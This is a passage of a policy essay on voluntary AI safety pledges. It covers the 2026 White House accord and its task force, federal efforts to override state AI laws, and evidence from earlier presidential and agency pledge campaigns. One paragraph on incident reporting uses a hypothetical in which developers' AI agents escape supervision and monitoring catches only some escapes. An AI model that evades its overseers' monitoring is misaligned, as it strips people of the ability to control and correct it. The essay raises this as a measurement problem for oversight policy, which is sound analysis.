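In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That answer fits the narrower reading of the 2023 commitments, in which the "current" frontier means the frontier on the day of release. Under the broader reading, OpenAI owed the public a report, but no official was in a position to object when the company chose the narrower one.

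Google delayed publishing a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at about the same time. The evidence is not strong enough to attribute both to the change of president. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable reasoning model, which gave American developers a commercial reason to hurry. Many signatories had also published little about safety while Biden was in office.

Five companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI) have now signed both safety pledges. Under the terms of the older one, they are still committed to providing watermarks and researching societal risks, which the newer accord dropped. No government office has taken on the job of asking them about these commitments, but a journalist could.

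### The task force behind the 2026 accord

Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord has a named group of officials responsible for following it up. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" in a social media post on 4 October. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Clayton chairs it, and the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

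*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The last of the deadlines that the companies accepted in December is 31 January, so the task force will have twelve days to find out whether they met it.

The group divided up its work at the start. According to Stan, Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord, while Michael is building a system for the labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules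 at that meeting.

What happens after February is unclear. Kupor told Curi that one outcome might be to divide AI regulation among federal agencies, but that it was too early to know what the group would recommend. Trump could extend the task force beyond its 120 days as easily as he announced it. But nobody has said publicly who would check a second audit or receive incident reports in 2028.

The accord could also lose its support while Trump is still president. Curi describes an administration in which Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have encouraged some oversight, while Michael and David Sacks worry about slowing the companies down. The official building the reporting system is among those most wary of new regulation. He may build it well, but a system that depends on a few senior people's interest can weaken when one of them changes jobs.

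A new president in January 2029 would almost certainly replace all four leaders. Some of the accord's terms also exist only as announcements. Stan notes that the White House published the December deadlines in a statement from its Rapid Response 47 account on X. The 47 refers to Trump as the 47th president, so his successor is unlikely to keep using the account.

Kupor and other officials believe that outside audits and reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law that rival those of traditional government oversight. If they are right, the accord's main safeguard lies inside the companies and would outlast any task force, because shareholders can sue no matter who is president and a damaging audit report stays in a company's files. But this works only as long as the audits continue, and the accord does not require a second one.

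### Attempts to override state AI laws

Supporters of statutes often say that laws last. Since 2025, opponents of state AI laws have tested that claim by challenging those laws in Congress, through the executive branch and in court.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a large tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing nearly all of their own AI laws for ten years. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Reconciliation bills must concern the budget, so senators rewrote the ban to require states to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted federal broadband money.

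On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, which left every state law in force. Republican leaders tried that autumn to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill, but dropped the idea in December for lack of support.

The Senate's lopsided vote to remove the ban makes the state laws look safer than they were. The House had already passed the provision, and it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Senators abandoned it after a compromise on a shorter ban collapsed, and many who voted to remove it had been willing to support some version a few days earlier. California's SB 53 was not yet law, and the legislature would have had little reason to pass it if the ban had made it unenforceable.

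Trump then tried to do some of the same work by executive order. The administration had already signalled its approach in July, when the AI Action Plan, as summarised in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), proposed taking a state's AI rules into account when awarding federal funds. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, went further. A president cannot preempt a state law by order, so Trump instructed agencies to use the powers they had:

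- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026.
- States with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband funding.
- White House advisers were to draft a proposal for Congress, which became the framework published in March 2026.

The attorney general created the litigation group on 9 January 2026 in a memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Its first target was a 2024 Colorado law that required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", for example in hiring or lending. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that this was the only state law Trump's order had singled out.

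Musk's xAI sued first, on 9 April 2026. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the company argued that the law compelled speech, burdened trade between states, was too vague and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April and relied on equal protection alone. It objected that companies would have to prevent unintended differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, and that the law exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the December order.

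Colorado backed down before a court had decided whether the law was constitutional. The state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, agreed to suspend enforcement before the law's start date of 30 June, according to FindKnowDo's *DOJ Seeks to Block Colorado AI Anti-Discrimination Law*. Legislators took up a bill that removes the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and moves the start to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). They had already postponed the law once, in 2025, when no lawsuit was pending, so the state was having doubts about the law before the federal government challenged it.

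Other state laws have held up better so far. In December 2025 xAI also sued over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. The trial court refused to block that law, and xAI appealed. ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) reports that the company sued Minnesota in July 2026 over its ban on technology that makes fake nude images of real people. Musk signed the White House accord two months later.

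The Colorado case offers little evidence of how SB 53 would fare in court. SB 53 has no rules on discrimination, so the Justice Department's equal protection argument would not apply. A challenge would more likely rest on compelled speech or interstate commerce. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ AI Litigation Task Force 2026* (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws the task force has been assessing, but the law has remained in force since January 2026.

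The campaign against state laws has the same weakness as Biden's order, because the next president could revoke Executive Order 14365 on the first day, disband the litigation group and withdraw from its cases. Only a statute or a court ruling would block the state laws in a way that a later president couldn't undo.

### Changes made by the legislators themselves

Negotiations with New York's governor weakened the state's RAISE Act more than the federal government has weakened any state AI law, leaving Colorado's aside. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. New York governors often sign a bill as passed after the legislature agrees to changes, known as chapter amendments, which it then approves when it returns in the new year.

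| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No such ban |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

Only the bill's ban on dangerous releases could have stopped a company from putting a model on the market. Without it, the law mostly requires companies to publish and report information. But the amendments added an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, so the law will have permanent staff to monitor it, which neither White House safety pledge has.

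The European Union has delayed parts of its AI Act rather than removing them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards companies would need were not ready. In 2026 the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. The rules for uses such as screening job applicants or assessing credit moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

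Even a delay required a new law, which needed a majority in the Parliament and the support of at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If legislators had not agreed in time, the original rules would have begun to apply in August 2026. The ban on certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, stayed in force. So did the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on schedule.

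In Colorado, New York and Brussels, the largest cuts and delays came before the duties took effect. At that stage, companies that have not yet hired compliance staff save the most from a postponement, and nobody has yet benefited from the rule. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a statute is most vulnerable to cuts and delays between the vote and the start date. The annual audits in Illinois, which do not begin until 2028, are now in that period.

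### How each instrument ends

A new president can end an executive order in an afternoon, but only by signing and publishing a document. Ending a pledge takes less effort and may leave no record.

| What ends | What it takes | How outsiders would know |
|---|---|---|
| A company's promise | The company changes what it does | Someone outside notices, or an employee talks |
| Official interest in a pledge | Staff leave or turn to other work | Usually there is no announcement |
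| An executive order | The president's signature | A published order |
| Enforcement of a statute | Officials stop bringing cases, or a court orders a pause | A court order is public; inaction is hard to see |
| A state statute | A vote of the legislature and the governor's signature, a court ruling, or an act of Congress | Recorded votes or a published judgment |
| An EU regulation | A Commission proposal and majorities in the Parliament and among member states | Months of public debate and a published amendment |

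Statutes are less secure than their supporters sometimes imply. New York's legislators weakened the RAISE Act within a year of passing it, and an attorney general who dislikes a law can leave it unenforced without telling anyone. Still, readers can compare the two versions of the act and find out who voted for the change, whereas nobody can show that the 2023 commitments have stopped influencing a signatory, or say when they did.

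Inaction also has opposite effects on the two instruments. The European rules on high-risk systems would have started on time if legislators had done nothing in 2026, whereas companies will have no dates to meet under the accord after 12 February 2027 unless the White House acts.

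## What earlier presidential pledge campaigns achieved

Presidents and federal agencies asked companies for public promises long before the AI pledges, and economists have had decades to measure some of the results. Presidents personally led three of the six campaigns below. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Energy Department ran the other three, which are less exact precedents for the AI pledges but produced better data.

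| Campaign | Who led it | What companies promised | Pressure behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage truce, 1929 | President Hoover | Not to cut wages | Hoover's public appeals; fear of unions |
| Pay and price standards, 1978 | President Carter | Pay rises of no more than 7 per cent a year; slower price rises | Possible loss of federal contracts |
| 33/50 Program, 1991 | EPA | To help halve releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995 | Published pollution figures; expected regulation |
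| Climate Challenge, 1994 | Energy Department | To limit greenhouse gas emissions from power plants | The chance of a climate law |
| Climate VISION, 2003 | Energy Department, to meet a target set by President George W. Bush | To cut emissions per unit of output | Little beyond publicity |
| Drug price freeze, 2018 | President Trump | To defer price rises | Trump's criticism of Pfizer by name |

### Hoover's wage truce

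After the stock market crash of October 1929, President Herbert Hoover called business leaders to Washington. On 21 November he met the heads of 23 large companies, including General Motors, Ford and U.S. Steel. They authorised him to announce that they would "not initiate any movement for wage reduction". Union leaders agreed the same afternoon not to seek higher wages. Two weeks later, Hoover made the same request to more than 400 executives and trade association officials.

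Most of the 23 companies seem to have kept their word for almost two years. Rose (2010), in *Hoover's Truce*, searched newspapers and annual reports for the date when each company first cut its hourly wages, and found dates for 13. Only one of these had cut wages before October 1931, when U.S. Steel and several others did so together. That was about 26 months after the economy had peaked, whereas in the downturn of 1920–21 most of these companies had cut wages after about 14 months.

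However, companies applied the promise only to hourly pay. They shortened the working week, so average weekly earnings had fallen to 88 per cent of their 1929 level by May 1931. A worker on 60 cents an hour whose week fell from 50 hours to 44 would have lost $3.60 of a $30 wage without the employer breaking the pledge. Hoover had not defined "wages", and he sometimes encouraged companies to share out the available work in this way.

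It is harder to establish whether the companies would have held wages anyway. Hoover had invited the leaders of the largest companies, and large companies generally waited longer to cut wages. In a survey from the period, companies with more than 10,000 workers made their first wage cut, on average, in November 1931, about five months later than smaller ones.

To allow for this, Rose compared the companies at the November meeting with others among the country's 200 largest, using the 55 or so for which records survive. Those that met Hoover waited 2.9 months longer on average to cut wages. The estimate stayed the same after Rose adjusted for differences between industries, but it became much less certain, consistent with anything from no delay to about six months. Without four companies that had cut wages unusually early, the estimated delay fell to 1.3 months, and to about two weeks after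 adjusting for industry. The larger December meeting had no detectable effect on the industries best represented there.

*What - or Who - Started the Great Depression?* (Ohanian, 2009) gives Hoover a far larger role. In this account, companies did not cut wages because Hoover offered to protect them from unions. Prices were falling, so an unchanged hourly wage became more expensive for employers, and by late 1931 real hourly earnings in manufacturing had risen more than 10 per cent. Employers responded by cutting jobs and hours. Ohanian put manufacturers' recorded wages and working hours into a model of the economy and calculated that Hoover's programme had reduced national output by about 18 per cent by the end of 1931.

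That calculation assumes that Hoover caused the high wages, which is the claim Rose tested. It also treats them as permanent. Ohanian notes that earlier research used the same wage figures but treated the high wages as temporary and left out the shorter working week, and it found a fall in output of only about 4 per cent. Amaral and MacGee found that the average real wage across the economy hardly changed between 1929 and 1933, although real wages rose a lot in some industries. In their model, tight money combined with rigid wages explains only a quarter of the fall in output.

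Rose's paper is the better evidence on whether the pledge changed companies' behaviour, but it compares companies with one another, so it would miss a delay that affected all of them. Newspapers covered Hoover's meetings heavily, and companies that had not attended may have felt the same pressure. If Ohanian is even partly right, the pledge did harm because companies kept it, and counting kept promises would have made it look like a success.

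### Carter's pay and price standards

President Jimmy Carter announced wage and price standards in October 1978, when consumer prices were rising by about 9 per cent a year. He asked employers to limit increases in pay and benefits to 7 per cent a year, and companies to hold annual price increases to half a percentage point below their 1976–77 average. A company that had been raising prices by 8 per cent a year could therefore raise them by 7.5 per cent. A small White House agency, the Council on Wage and Price Stability, monitored the results.

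Congress had not given Carter power to control wages or prices, so he used federal contracts instead. He ordered agencies to require companies with contracts worth more than $5 million to certify that they were following the standards. The trade unions sued, but in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979) a federal appeals court upheld the order under a 1949 law that lets the president set purchasing policy to promote "economy" and "efficiency". The court reasoned that lower prices would save the government money, and that the standards were not compulsory controls because no company has a right to a federal contract.

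This is the clearest example of a president attaching a legal penalty to a voluntary standard without a new statute, but the precedent may have weakened since. President Biden used the same 1949 law to require federal contractors' staff to be vaccinated against Covid-19, and several appeals courts blocked the requirement.

Even with the contracts behind them, the standards did not stop inflation. Consumer prices rose by 13.3 per cent in 1979 and 12.5 per cent in 1980. Simply comparing inflation before and after the standards would be unfair to Carter, because the Iranian revolution pushed oil prices up sharply in 1979. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the standards more closely and titled its December 1980 report *The Voluntary Pay and Price Standards Have Had No Discernible Effect on Inflation*. The administration's own economists estimated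 that the pay standard had slowed wage growth by about a percentage point. That estimate depends on a forecast of how wages would have grown without the standard, and a forecast made during an oil shock could easily be wrong by that much.

The rules also let large pay rises count as small ones. Many union contracts raised pay automatically with the cost of living, and officials assumed 6 per cent inflation when valuing those clauses. A contract that gave workers 1 per cent plus full compensation for inflation therefore counted as a 7 per cent rise and met the standard. With inflation at 13 per cent, the same contract raised pay by 14 per cent. In the second year officials replaced the 7 per cent limit with a range of 7.5 to 9.5 per cent. President Reagan ended the programme nine days after he took office.

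### Pfizer's six-month freeze

In May 2018 President Trump predicted that drug companies would soon announce "massive" voluntary price cuts. Pfizer raised the prices of dozens of drugs on 1 July. Trump wrote on Twitter on 9 July that the company should be ashamed, and he spoke to its chief executive the next day. Pfizer then agreed to reverse the increases and not reinstate them until the end of the year or until Trump's plan for drug prices took effect, whichever came first. Several other large drug companies said they would not raise prices again that year.

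Pfizer kept its promise, and in November it announced that it would raise the prices of 41 drugs on 15 January 2019, most by 5 per cent.

The president's influence is easy to see here, because Pfizer had already raised its prices and reversed the increases a day after he complained. But the promise cost Pfizer little. If a drug earns $100 million a year, delaying a 5 per cent price rise by six months costs its maker about $2.5 million, and the higher price then applies for as long as the drug sells. The actual loss was smaller, because insurers negotiate discounts from the list prices that Pfizer froze.

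The freeze Trump won from the company he named did not spread far through the industry either. The Associated Press counted 395 price increases and 24 cuts for brand-name drugs in June and July 2018.

### The 33/50 Program

The EPA launched its 33/50 Program in 1991 to reduce releases of 17 toxic chemicals. It was named for its two national goals, which were to cut releases from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995. Officials wrote to the chief executives of thousands of companies, and about 1,300 companies signed up. These were about a sixth of the eligible companies but were responsible for more than 60 per cent of the releases.

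The EPA demanded very little of participating companies, which did not have to set targets and could leave without penalty. In return, they received a certificate and favourable publicity. According to Innes and Sam (2008), the EPA denied offering participants fewer inspections, though companies may have hoped for them. Some companies already had a reason to improve their reputations. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes how an advertisement about major polluters led the companies it featured most prominently to approach the EPA immediately with promises.

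By 1995, releases of the 17 chemicals had fallen by 55 per cent. EPA (1999) declared the goals "met and exceeded", and on its own figures it was right. But the goals covered the whole country, so they included cuts by companies that had never joined and cuts made before the programme existed. For both reasons, GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994) concluded that most of the reductions reported by then could not readily be credited to the programme.

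#### Cuts that were coming anyway

*Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008) lists several reasons to doubt that the programme caused the fall in releases. One is the choice of 1988 as the starting point. If releases in 1988 were 100 units, they were about 85 by 1991, the programme's first year, and 45 by 1995. Measuring from 1988 therefore credits the programme with 15 units that had already disappeared by 1991. Companies that had already cut their releases had good reason to join, since they could be recognised for those cuts.

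A second reason is that two of the 17 chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, already required their elimination by 1996. These two made up only 14 per cent of releases in 1988, but their releases fell by 86 per cent during the programme, compared with 40 per cent for the other 15, so they accounted for roughly a quarter of the total reduction.

Congress had also listed all 17 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants in 1990, so companies could expect strict limits on them later. And since 1989 the public had been able to look up what each factory released, which embarrassed some companies into acting.

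#### How a selection effect works

Comparing participants with other companies accounts for trends that affected everyone, but not for differences between the kinds of company that did and did not join. Figures in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) show how much these differences matter. The last column below is each comparison's estimate of the cut due to the programme.

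| Comparison, 1991–95 | Cut by participants | Cut by others | Apparent effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 41.8% | Not counted | 41.8 points |
| All companies the EPA contacted | 41.8% | 30.4% | 11.4 points |
| Publicly owned companies in their sample | 42.4% | 43.6% | –1.2 points |

The first row gives the kind of figure used in publicity. In the second row, about three quarters of the apparent effect disappears, because companies outside the programme were also cutting their releases. In the third row, it disappears entirely. Among publicly traded companies, those that stayed out of the programme did slightly better.

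A programme with no effect could produce the gap in the second row, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, whether or not they join, publicly owned companies cut their releases by 43 per cent, perhaps because investors and newspapers watch them closely, and privately owned companies cut theirs by 28 per cent. If public companies produce 90 per cent of the participants' releases, the participants' total falls by 41.5 per cent (0.9 × 43 + 0.1 × 28). If they produce 20 per cent of the other companies' releases, that total falls by 31 per cent (0.2 × 43 + 0.8 × 28). The difference in ownership accounts for the entire gap of 10.5 percentage points.

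The real companies may have differed in other ways, and the sample of 368 publicly owned companies may not be typical. A selection effect can also work in the opposite direction. A useful programme could appear to have failed if the dirtiest companies join because they are in trouble and find it harder than others to clean up.

#### What the studies found

Economists have tried to correct for these problems by first estimating how likely each company was to join, based on its size, its past pollution and the political pressure on it. They then test whether joining made a difference beyond what those characteristics would predict. They have not agreed. (Two of them share a surname. Madhu Khanna worked on the studies with Damon and Bi, and Neha Khanna on those with Vidovic.)

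Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry from 1991 to 1993 and found that joining the programme led to a statistically significant fall in releases. Joining also lowered companies' immediate return on investment, which suggests that they made some real effort to cut releases. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied 19 industry groups up to 1995 and concluded that the decline in releases was part of a trend that would have continued without the programme.

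Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals and examined individual factories instead of whole companies. Joining seemed to reduce releases in some industries but not in others, and some companies may have sent more of the chemicals for recycling instead of using less of them.

Later research concentrated on which factories had taken part. The EPA counted a company as a participant even if only one of its factories joined, and Bi and Khanna found that just 1,033 of the 5,832 factories belonging to participating companies had done so. If joining cut a factory's releases by an extra 10 points and all the factories were the same size, a study that treated all 5,832 as participants would find an average effect of less than 2 points and might dismiss it as noise. Their 2012 paper, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, used the correct list and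 found that participating factories cut their releases significantly faster than others.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011) also used factory records but found no effect. They compared factories that had joined with factories that had not joined but were owned by participating companies. When they applied Bi and Khanna's method to their own data, joining appeared to increase releases slightly.

The programme may well have done some good, particularly in the chemical industry. Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016) found that participants kept cutting their releases, and by larger amounts, after it ended in 1995, although companies that were already improving might have done the same without it. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found that participants cut their releases by about 11 percentage points more than others across all companies, and by about 13 points more in a comparison of factories owned by participating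 companies. Both differences are far smaller than the 55 per cent reduction that the EPA could advertise.

### The electricity industry and the climate

In 1994 the Energy Department started Climate Challenge, under which electric utilities promised to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Each utility could choose to return to its 1990 emissions, produce less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity, or just pay for particular projects such as planting trees. The programme was part of President Clinton's climate plan, but the department signed the agreements.

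Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, compared participating and non-participating utilities from 1995 to 2000. On average, they found no significant difference in emissions between the two groups. However, utilities that joined early reduced their emissions more than those that joined late, whose participation was largely symbolic.

An average can hide this. Suppose early joiners cut their emissions rate by 6 per cent, late joiners by nothing and outsiders by 3 per cent. If the two groups of joiners are equally large, participants as a whole cut theirs by 3 per cent, the same as outsiders. The programme would seem to have had no effect, even though early joiners cut their rate by twice as much as outsiders.

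The early joiners had faced more political pressure from their states and had closer ties to the industry's trade association. By the time the others signed, the programme already had a good reputation, which they could share with little effort. The threat of a federal law had also faded after Clinton's proposed energy tax failed in 1993 and his party lost control of Congress the following year. Bi and Khanna's 2008 draft reported a similar split in the 33/50 Program, where factories that joined in 1991 made the largest cuts and those that joined later did no better than factories that didn't join.

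In an earlier study of large utilities in the eastern United States, Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider (2000) also found that joining Climate Challenge had no effect on emissions. The utilities that predicted the largest voluntary cuts tended to make the smallest ones.

Climate VISION followed in 2003. President Bush had set a national goal of reducing greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of economic output by 18 per cent in ten years, and the Energy Department asked trade associations to contribute. This kind of target allows total emissions to grow. If an industry's output rises by 30 per cent and its emissions per unit fall by 18 per cent, its total emissions rise by nearly 7 per cent, yet it still meets the goal. The administration expected a fall of 14 per cent without any new policy, so most of the promised improvement was expected anyway.

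The Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) reviewed the programme in 2006. The fifteen participating industry groups represented at least 40 per cent of US emissions, but the Energy Department had no system for tracking whether each group was completing the steps it had agreed to, and no written policy on what to do about a group that fell behind. The auditors warned that the department would struggle to measure what the programme had achieved, because companies would have made some of the cuts anyway and several voluntary programmes counted the same cuts.

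Weak goals were a common problem in this period. Environmental Protection's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008) describes a paper by Darnall and Sides that combined nine earlier studies of voluntary environmental programmes and found disappointing results. Darnall suggested that some companies outside the programmes had set themselves stronger goals than the programmes required.

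### What carries over to AI

The 33/50 studies could disagree so precisely because federal law required factories to report their toxic releases every year, whether or not they had joined the program. Researchers could therefore compare participants with non-participants. The second and third rows of the table above depend on the non-participants' reports. The nearest equivalent for AI is Wang and colleagues' scoring of the 2023 commitments, which relied on what signatories chose to publish and had no data on companies that had not signed to compare them with.

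The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is closest to the older campaigns. Electricity prices are public, regulators keep records of what each company asked for, and many data centre owners have not signed. A researcher could follow Rose's approach and test whether signatories accepted higher charges than similar non-signatories in the same states. They would also need to check for an existing trend, because states were writing stricter tariffs before March 2026.

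Safety has no unit like a tonne of solvent or a dollar an hour. The number of incidents a company reports depends on how hard it looks for them. Suppose one developer's agents escape supervision 100 times in a year and its monitoring catches 80 of the escapes, while a rival has 200 escapes and catches 20. The first developer is safer but reports four times as many escapes. A pledge that improved monitoring could thus make a signatory look worse, as long as it reported honestly. Factories' reports also had flaws, but regulators could check a claim about a chemical against what a factory bought and shipped, whereas an undetected escape may leave nothing to check.

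Small samples are another obstacle. Rose compared 13 companies that had met Hoover with about 40 that had not, and could not tell a three-month delay from no delay. The 2026 accord has six signatories, and only a handful of other American companies train comparable models, so no statistical method is likely to isolate its effect. Comparing each company with its own past is more realistic, provided someone records the starting point. The auditors due by 31 December 2026 could do this by listing the controls each company had on the day it signed. Otherwise the companies may later receive credit for work done before they signed, as participants in the 33/50 Program did for cuts made as far back as 1988.

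AI companies will probably adapt to pledges as earlier companies did, without breaking their word. Employers who made promises to Hoover protected hourly pay but cut hours, and Carter's rules let a 14 per cent rise count as 7 per cent. Similarly, an AI developer that had promised only to test models before public release, as in 2023, could keep a risky model for internal use, although the 2026 accord makes this harder.

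Given the split between early and late joiners, even many new signatories might add little to what the accord's first six are doing. Wang and colleagues' study found a similar gap between the July and September 2023 signatories, although a selection effect could also explain it.

Presidential pressure worked fastest on Pfizer, which had raised its prices publicly and could reverse the increases within days. Trump could check the prices himself. A president who called an AI developer about weak internal controls would have to rely on the company or its auditor to learn whether they had improved.

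## Whether pledges lead to laws or hold them off

Four earlier pledges, on foreign investment, air travel, sexual images and online privacy, each had a binding counterpart or a proposed one. A law that follows a pledge may have had other causes. But if the pledge helped lead to the law, the law should contain something that appeared in the pledge before it appeared in any bill or draft rule.

| Pledge | Binding rule on the same subject | What the two have in common |
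|---|---|---|
| Companies limit investment abroad, 1965 | Executive order, January 1968 | A ceiling based on each company's past investment |
| Airlines look after stranded passengers, September 2022 | Refund rule, April 2024; aviation statute, May 2024 | A public comparison of airlines' promises, but not the refund duty |
| AI developers keep sexual images out of training data, September 2024 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | The subject, but none of the duties |
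| Advertisers honour a Do Not Track signal, February 2012 | No federal law | Nothing to compare |

### Johnson's limits on foreign investment

In early 1965 the United States was paying out more dollars abroad than it took in, and foreign governments could exchange those dollars for American gold. President Lyndon Johnson asked banks and companies to send less money overseas. The Commerce Department asked several hundred large companies to improve their own balance of payments, the money they brought into the country minus the money they sent out, by 15 to 20 per cent in a year. A company could meet that target by exporting more or borrowing in Europe, without cutting back on foreign factories. American direct investment abroad rose by at least a third that year.

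In December 1965 the department made its request more precise, asking companies to limit their average investment in developed countries during 1965 and 1966 to 135 per cent of their yearly average for 1962–64.

On 1 January 1968, six weeks after Britain devalued the pound and put the dollar under pressure, Johnson made the limits compulsory. Companies could send no new capital to most of continental Western Europe. They could invest up to 65 per cent of their 1965–66 average in a group of countries that included Britain and Japan, and up to 110 per cent in developing countries. Anyone who deliberately broke the rules risked prison.

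Johnson did this without Congress, through an executive order based on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 and a national emergency President Truman had declared in 1950 over the Korean War. The companies had therefore faced a threat the president could carry out alone. The controls lasted until January 1974.

The voluntary programme probably helped, because companies had been reporting their figures to the Commerce Department for almost three years. Officials therefore knew roughly how much each was investing, and they had seen a loose target fail. But the switch also left companies that had cooperated worse off than those that hadn't. If one company had held its British investment to $8 million a year in 1965–66 while a rival had let its own rise to $14 million, the 65 per cent limit would have allowed the first company $5.2 million and the rival $9.1 million. A frontier developer might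 fear a similar disadvantage if a later law based each developer's duties on its existing practices.

### The airlines' promises of 2022

In August 2022, after a summer of cancelled flights, Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg wrote to the chief executives of the largest airlines. He told them his department would soon publish a dashboard comparing what each airline promised to provide passengers if it caused a long delay. Within about two weeks, most of the airlines had improved their customer service plans. According to the department, none of the ten largest airlines had previously guaranteed meals or hotel rooms. Eventually, all ten guaranteed meals and nine guaranteed hotel rooms.

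The airlines' promises worked much like a White House pledge, except that a cabinet secretary asked for them rather than the president's staff. Unlike the AI pledges, they became legally enforceable as soon as an airline wrote them into its customer service plan, because a federal rule already required airlines to follow those plans.

The FAA Reauthorization Act, which Congress passed in May 2024, entitles passengers to a refund if the airline cancels their flight, or delays it by three hours (six for international flights), and they choose not to travel. The Transportation Department had issued a rule with the same thresholds three weeks earlier. The airlines' promises covered meals, hotels and rebooking, so they were not the source of either the rule or the statute. The department had proposed its rule at the start of August 2022, before Buttigieg sent the letter, in response to many complaints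 during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The promises did influence less prominent parts of the statute. It requires the department to keep publishing dashboards and to direct airlines to have a policy on reimbursing passengers for meals and hotels when the airline is at fault. It sets no minimum for that reimbursement. Biden's officials had begun work on a rule that could have set one, but the Trump administration dropped it in September 2025.

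So Congress made the comparison permanent but let the airlines decide most of what they promised. A similar statute for the 2026 accord would be easy to write. It could require a public table showing whether each developer had hired an auditor, who the auditor was and when the audit finished.

### Sexual images and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

On 12 September 2024 the Biden White House announced industry promises on image-based sexual abuse, which includes sharing intimate pictures without consent and using AI to make fake ones. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their models for this kind of misuse. They also promised to remove nude images from their training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model".

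President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act eight months later, on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish such images, real or fake, without the person's consent. Since May 2026, it has required online platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces the removal duty and, unlike in most deception cases, can seek fines for a first violation.

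The pledge did not prompt the bill that became the Act. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had introduced it, with its 48-hour deadline, in June 2024, almost three months before the pledge. The pledge concerns how developers build a model, while the Act covers what people post and what platforms leave up, so a developer could train a model on thousands of nude photographs without breaking the Act.

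The pledge may have brought the problem some publicity, but other explanations for the law's passage are stronger. Teenage victims and their parents campaigned for the bill, Melania Trump supported it, and Meta, Snap and other platforms endorsed it. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The pledge did not stop the law either, perhaps because no company could claim that cleaner training data would remove a picture from a website.

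### Do Not Track

On 23 February 2012 the Obama White House published a "Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights" and asked Congress to turn it into law. At the same event, the Digital Advertising Alliance, a trade group, announced that its members would honour a Do Not Track signal within the year. The signal would let users tell every website, through one browser setting, that they did not want to be tracked. The companies involved, including Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL, delivered almost 90 per cent of the advertising based on people's browsing. The White House said the FTC could enforce the promise.

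The promise failed because the two sides had never agreed on what it meant:

- **Tracking.** Privacy groups wanted companies to stop collecting data about people who sent the signal. The advertisers meant that they would stop using the data to choose advertisements, and kept exceptions for market research and product development. If someone with the setting switched on read about cancer treatment, an advertising company could still record the visit.
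- **Choice.** The advertisers had promised to respect a choice that the user made. In May 2012 Microsoft said its next browser would send the signal unless users turned it off. The advertisers replied that a default was not a choice, and in October the alliance said it would not penalise members that ignored such signals.

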